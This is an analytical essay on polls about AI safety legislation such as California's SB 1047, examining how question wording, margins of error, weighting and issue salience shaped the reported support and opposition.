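Respondents learned that the proposal would make companies test the most powerful AI systems before release. If a test showed that a system could help create biological weapons or shut down the power grid, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the attorney general. The description mentioned no costs or opposing arguments. Support rose to 82% after respondents heard more about the main provisions.

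This is good evidence that voters liked the idea of testing dangerous AI before release, but weaker evidence that they supported SB 1047, which also covered shutdowns and audits. The bill's backers did not distinguish between the two. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) cites "77% of California voters favoring the bill". It also claims that "over two-thirds" distrusted technology companies on safety, but the figure was 66%. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, said that "the vast majority of Californians" supported the bill.

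Rosenblatt's firm, Bold Decision, conducted the Chamber's poll online in August, questioning 1,005 likely voters (Rosenblatt, 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*). Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs, and rated how important it was for the state to lead the industry. They then read that SB 1047 would create a new regulatory agency, that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave. After that, 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral.

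The Chamber told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language. The bill did allow large fines, but its thresholds excluded nearly all small startups, and respondents were given no argument for the bill. Senator Wiener called the poll a "push poll", but strictly that term means a campaign call that only pretends to be a survey. Bold Decision recorded real answers, and the Chamber eventually published the questions, so "loaded question" is a fairer description. The question still didn't produce a majority against the bill.

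The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, also ran several polls. In its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), from July, respondents read arguments from both sides, and 59% supported the bill. AIPI's *Poll* found 65% support in early August, and another AIPI poll found 70% later that month. The early August poll took place only a few days before the Chamber's, so a change in public opinion is unlikely to explain the Chamber's 28%.

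After critics complained about the earlier polls, AIPI's director wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, who was sceptical of the bill. Respondents read that the bill might harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, and that future models might help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that in September, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

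The table also includes one national poll, Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024).

| Poll | Sample | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | 800 likely California voters | None against | 77% | Not given | Not given |
| AIPI, July | 1,000 Californians | Both sides | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| Chamber of Commerce, August | 1,005 likely California voters | Only against | 28% | 46% | 26% |
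| Economic Security Project Action, September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | None against | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September | 1,018 likely California voters | Both sides | 62% | 25% | About 13% |

The joint poll is the best guide to what Californians thought, because a supporter and a critic both agreed to the wording. Its 62% is close to AIPI's July result, which suggests the July question was not badly slanted.

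But support was weaker than the headline figures suggest. In July, 59% of respondents supported the bill, but only 52% wanted Governor Newsom to sign it. Only 47% wanted their legislators to vote for it, and 38% were unsure. In the joint poll, support fell to 48% when respondents read who was on each side, with Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton among the supporters and Nancy Pelosi among the critics.

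Leaving out "not sure" as an answer can hide this uncertainty. AIPI's July poll didn't offer it when asking whether the bill was too aggressive, "just right" or not aggressive enough, and 60% chose "just right". The national poll offered "not sure" when it asked about support for the bill, but not when it asked whether Newsom should sign it. Support was 78% on the first question and 80% on the second, while opposition was 12% and then 20%. The press release used the 80% figure in its headline.

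### Sampling error

Pollsters publish a margin of error because a different sample of people would have given slightly different answers. For a random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If 77% of a random sample of 1,000 support a bill, that gives

1.96 × √(0.77 × 0.23 / 1,000) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points.

About 95 of 100 such samples would give a result that differs from the true share by no more than roughly the margin of error. That margin is 2.9 points for Binder's sample of 800. The firm reported 3.5 points because pollsters usually quote the margin for an even split, where it is largest.

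Weighting increases a poll's margin of error. If a sample has too few young men, the pollster counts each of them more heavily, so the result depends more on a few people. AIPI's July poll had 1,000 respondents and a margin of error of 5.2 points, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample of that size. If AIPI calculated the margin in the standard way, its sample was about as informative as a simple random sample of 355 people.

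The margin is also much bigger for subgroups. AIPI's *New Poll* reports that 64% of voters working in the tech industry supported SB 1047. If 100 of the 1,000 respondents worked in tech (an invented number), the simple margin would be about 9 points, or about 16 with the same effect from weighting. Support among tech workers could then be anywhere from 48% to 80%.

The formula for a margin of error assumes that the pollster chose people at random. Many online panels are made up of volunteers, and the formula can't measure how they differ from everyone else, so a stated margin is better read as a minimum. The methodology note for Economic Security Project Action's poll says that its margin doesn't reflect bias in who joins the panel or who responds.

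### Wording, unfamiliarity and the habit of agreeing

Sampling error of three to five points can't explain a 49-point gap. The wording probably accounts for most of it, but the two polls also differed in their dates and methods. A better test of the wording's effect is to split one sample at random and ask each half a different question.

TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) comes close to such an experiment. Morning Consult conducted it in November 2025 for TechNet, the industry group that fought the Illinois audit. The poll split 1,978 registered voters into two groups, though the published results don't show whether the split was random. One group read a statement that "individual states" should have no control over how companies develop AI products for everyone else. The other read the same statement about "large states like California or Texas".

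| Wording | Respondents | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Individual states" | 958 | 64% | 17% |
| "Large states like California or Texas" | 1,020 | 60% | 23% |

The margin of error for a difference between two groups combines the sampling error of both. For agreement it is about 4.3 points, so the drop of about 4 points could be chance. Disagreement rose by about 6 points, which is more than its margin of 3.5. If respondents were randomly assigned to the groups, naming two states made them more likely to disagree. This modest effect came from changing a few words, while the wording of the 2024 polls differed by whole paragraphs.

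A bigger problem with TechNet's poll was that agreeing with any of its eleven agree-or-disagree statements favoured TechNet's side. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, especially if they haven't thought about the subject. Between 60% and 72% agreed with each statement. Some of that agreement may come from this tendency, but nobody can tell how much, because the poll didn't give any group an opposing statement, such as "states should be free to set their own AI rules".

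The order made only a small difference. Near the start, 71% preferred one national policy to "50 individual states mandating their own", and 75% did after the run of statements. TechNet reported the 75% in its summary. It also wrote there that 68% think state and local authorities "should not set security standards" for AI, but the question was about *national* security standards, which few people would expect local authorities to set.

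All these effects are worse when respondents have never heard of a bill, because they can judge it only by the poll's description. In the Chamber's poll, 87% had heard "a lot" or "some" about AI recently, but that doesn't mean they had heard of SB 1047. Neither the Chamber's published questions nor AIPI's July questionnaire included a question about whether people knew of the bill before reading a description of it.

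One remedy is to let people study the subject first. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, had 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado deliberate on the proposals in Colorado's 2024 AI law, and compared them with control groups. This method can show what people might think after hearing more, which may differ from what the public thinks now. The Colorado group was also small, and the law concerned automated decisions rather than frontier models.

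### Californians, Americans and the companies

The Binder poll and the national poll used nearly the same description of SB 1047 and found almost identical support, 77% among likely California voters and 78% among registered voters nationwide. Support therefore depended far more on the description of the bill than on whether the respondents were Californians or Americans nationwide.

The two polls survey different populations. Wiener would need a California poll to support a claim that Californians want the bill. A national poll would come closer to showing what the people affected want, because the bill would have raised costs and reduced risks in other states too, but it leaves out everyone abroad. It also counts each person equally, so a founder who could lose access to a model has no more influence on the result than someone who would never notice the law.

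Likewise, the claim that 90% of Utah voters supported HB 286 requires a sample of Utah voters, and a claim about a congressional district requires a sample of that district's voters. Public Policy Polling took a district sample for Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026), which surveyed Representative Jay Obernolte's constituents. The sponsor, an advocacy group, reported that 56% opposed his efforts to "weaken" California's laws on catastrophic risk. The survey came out on 22 May. Tech Oversight Project (2026) cited the results again in a June statement against the Obernolte–Trahan bill, but the bill's draft had appeared only on the day of the statement, so respondents could not have been judging its text.

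None of these polls measures the views of the companies that a frontier law binds. There are only a handful of such companies, and a random sample of 1,000 adults would almost certainly include none of their executives. Polling their employees would not establish the companies' positions either, since an engineer at Google could support SB 1047 while Google opposed it. Companies state their positions in letters and testimony.

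Opponents mainly answered the polls by arguing that opposition to the bill was broad. Semafor's *The brewing storm over California's AI bill* (2024) reports that Wiener called his bill "overwhelmingly popular among Californians" and the opposition a small, vocal minority. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, accused him of falsely claiming that opposition was narrow. Casado wrote that there was "massive public outcry" among researchers, academics, businesses and financiers, and he linked to prominent opponents.

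Neither a poll of voters nor a list of prominent opponents can show whether a claim about those groups is true. That would take a random sample of each group, which neither side had. Both men were partly right, since many researchers and investors objected and most voters who read a balanced description of the bill supported it. But Wiener's "small" was an understatement if he meant the public, because a quarter of likely voters in the joint poll opposed the bill.

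### Support for AI rules in 2025 and 2026

The best recent national evidence comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The centre has no stake in the bills, chose its panel at random and published its questions. Of 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March 2026, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. Among Republicans, 53% thought it had done too little.

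Later polls are consistent with this. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, in which 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,000 likely Georgia voters, nearly seven in ten wanted the federal government to do more instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves.

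These polls show that most people want more regulation, but not that they want a particular frontier bill. A person who answers "too little" may be thinking of her job or the chatbots her children use. She may also doubt that the government would regulate well. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) measures confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI separately. Democrats had become more sceptical of that ability than Republicans, although in Annenberg's survey they were much more likely than Republicans to say there was too little regulation.

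Results on which government should act vary much more, because the pollsters offered different choices. The table includes two Fox News polls, the later one taken from the network's May 2026 coverage, and *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a summary by the advocacy group Public Citizen.

| Poll | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, early 2026 | Federal or state governments taking the lead | Federal 52%, states 15%, not sure 33% |
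| TechNet, November 2025 | One national policy or 50 state policies, with no "don't know" | National 71%, states 29% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI | Industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Who should have a great deal of responsibility; more than one allowed | Industry 54%, federal government 51%, states 39% |
| Public Citizen, April 2026 | Whom voters trust to regulate AI | States, by more than three to one |

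Opponents of state laws can cite the first two rows, and supporters can cite the last. Annenberg's question is the most neutral of those that make people choose between federal and state government. It shows a clear preference for federal leadership, but a third of respondents had no opinion, an option TechNet's poll didn't offer. Respondents to the Chamber's 2024 poll also favoured federal action, by 51% to 25%, but that question came right after the hostile description of SB 1047.

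Wanting Congress to lead is also different from wanting it to stop the states. On the joint AIPI poll's question about what California should do if Congress remained inactive, 47% wanted the state to take the lead, while 34% wanted only the federal government to regulate AI. Someone could consistently choose the federal government in the Annenberg poll and California in the AIPI poll.

The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* reports that 57% of voters opposed letting Congress "block states from regulating artificial intelligence", with 19% in favour and 24% unsure. The institute, which campaigns against such preemption, ran the poll with YouGov in November 2025. The question specified that Congress would add the provision to a military spending bill, and some people may have objected to that method. The institute also claims "majorities across parties", but only 43% of Trump voters were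 opposed, compared with 25% in favour.

The same month, in YouGov's *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states from passing* (2025), 14,928 adults answered a plainer question that didn't mention military spending. Their answers fell into five groups, the largest with 30%, and no two groups add up to more than half. This result gives little support to the claim that most adults firmly oppose preemption. Neither poll described a law like the FRONTIER Act, which would replace some state duties with federal ones, so neither is good evidence for or against that bill.

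### How much the issue matters to voters

Breadth of support is the share of people who favour a proposal. Salience is how much the issue matters to them, which in an election means how far it decides their votes. A proposal that three-quarters of voters support can hardly affect an election if its salience is low.

WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll from September in which about seven in ten voters were more likely to back a candidate who supported stricter AI guardrails. Results like this may not mean that AI rules would decide votes, because the question offers a choice between two candidates who differ only on AI, while real candidates also differ on party, prices, healthcare and much else.

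In July 2024, AIPI asked respondents how a state representative's support for SB 1047 would affect their vote. Of those polled, 47% said it wouldn't make a difference, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for the representative and 16% said less likely. AIPI wants politicians to act on its polls, but it describes AI as less salient than other issues.

After the November 2026 elections, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI ranked last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. The two results can both be right, because a voter may have several major factors and Buchanan's figure appears to count only the main one. Data centres also raise local worries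 about electricity and water that have little to do with frontier safety.

In an election with 100,000 voters, a main-issue share of 1% would be 1,000 people. If they decided only on AI and split 77% to 23% in favour of safety rules, the candidate who supports the rules would get 770 of their votes and her opponent would get 230. That lead of 540 votes, or about half a percentage point, could decide a very close race, but most races aren't that close.

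People's preferences still matter when an issue has low salience. Buchanan's respondents also wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies. A legislator can reasonably vote for a law that most of her constituents want, even if few of them would punish her for voting against it. But a figure for support doesn't prove that many would.

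The best of the 2024 polls surveyed 1,018 likely California voters online in September. Respondents read a short description of SB 1047 and arguments that an advocate of AI regulation and a sceptic of the bill had worded together. After reading these, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.
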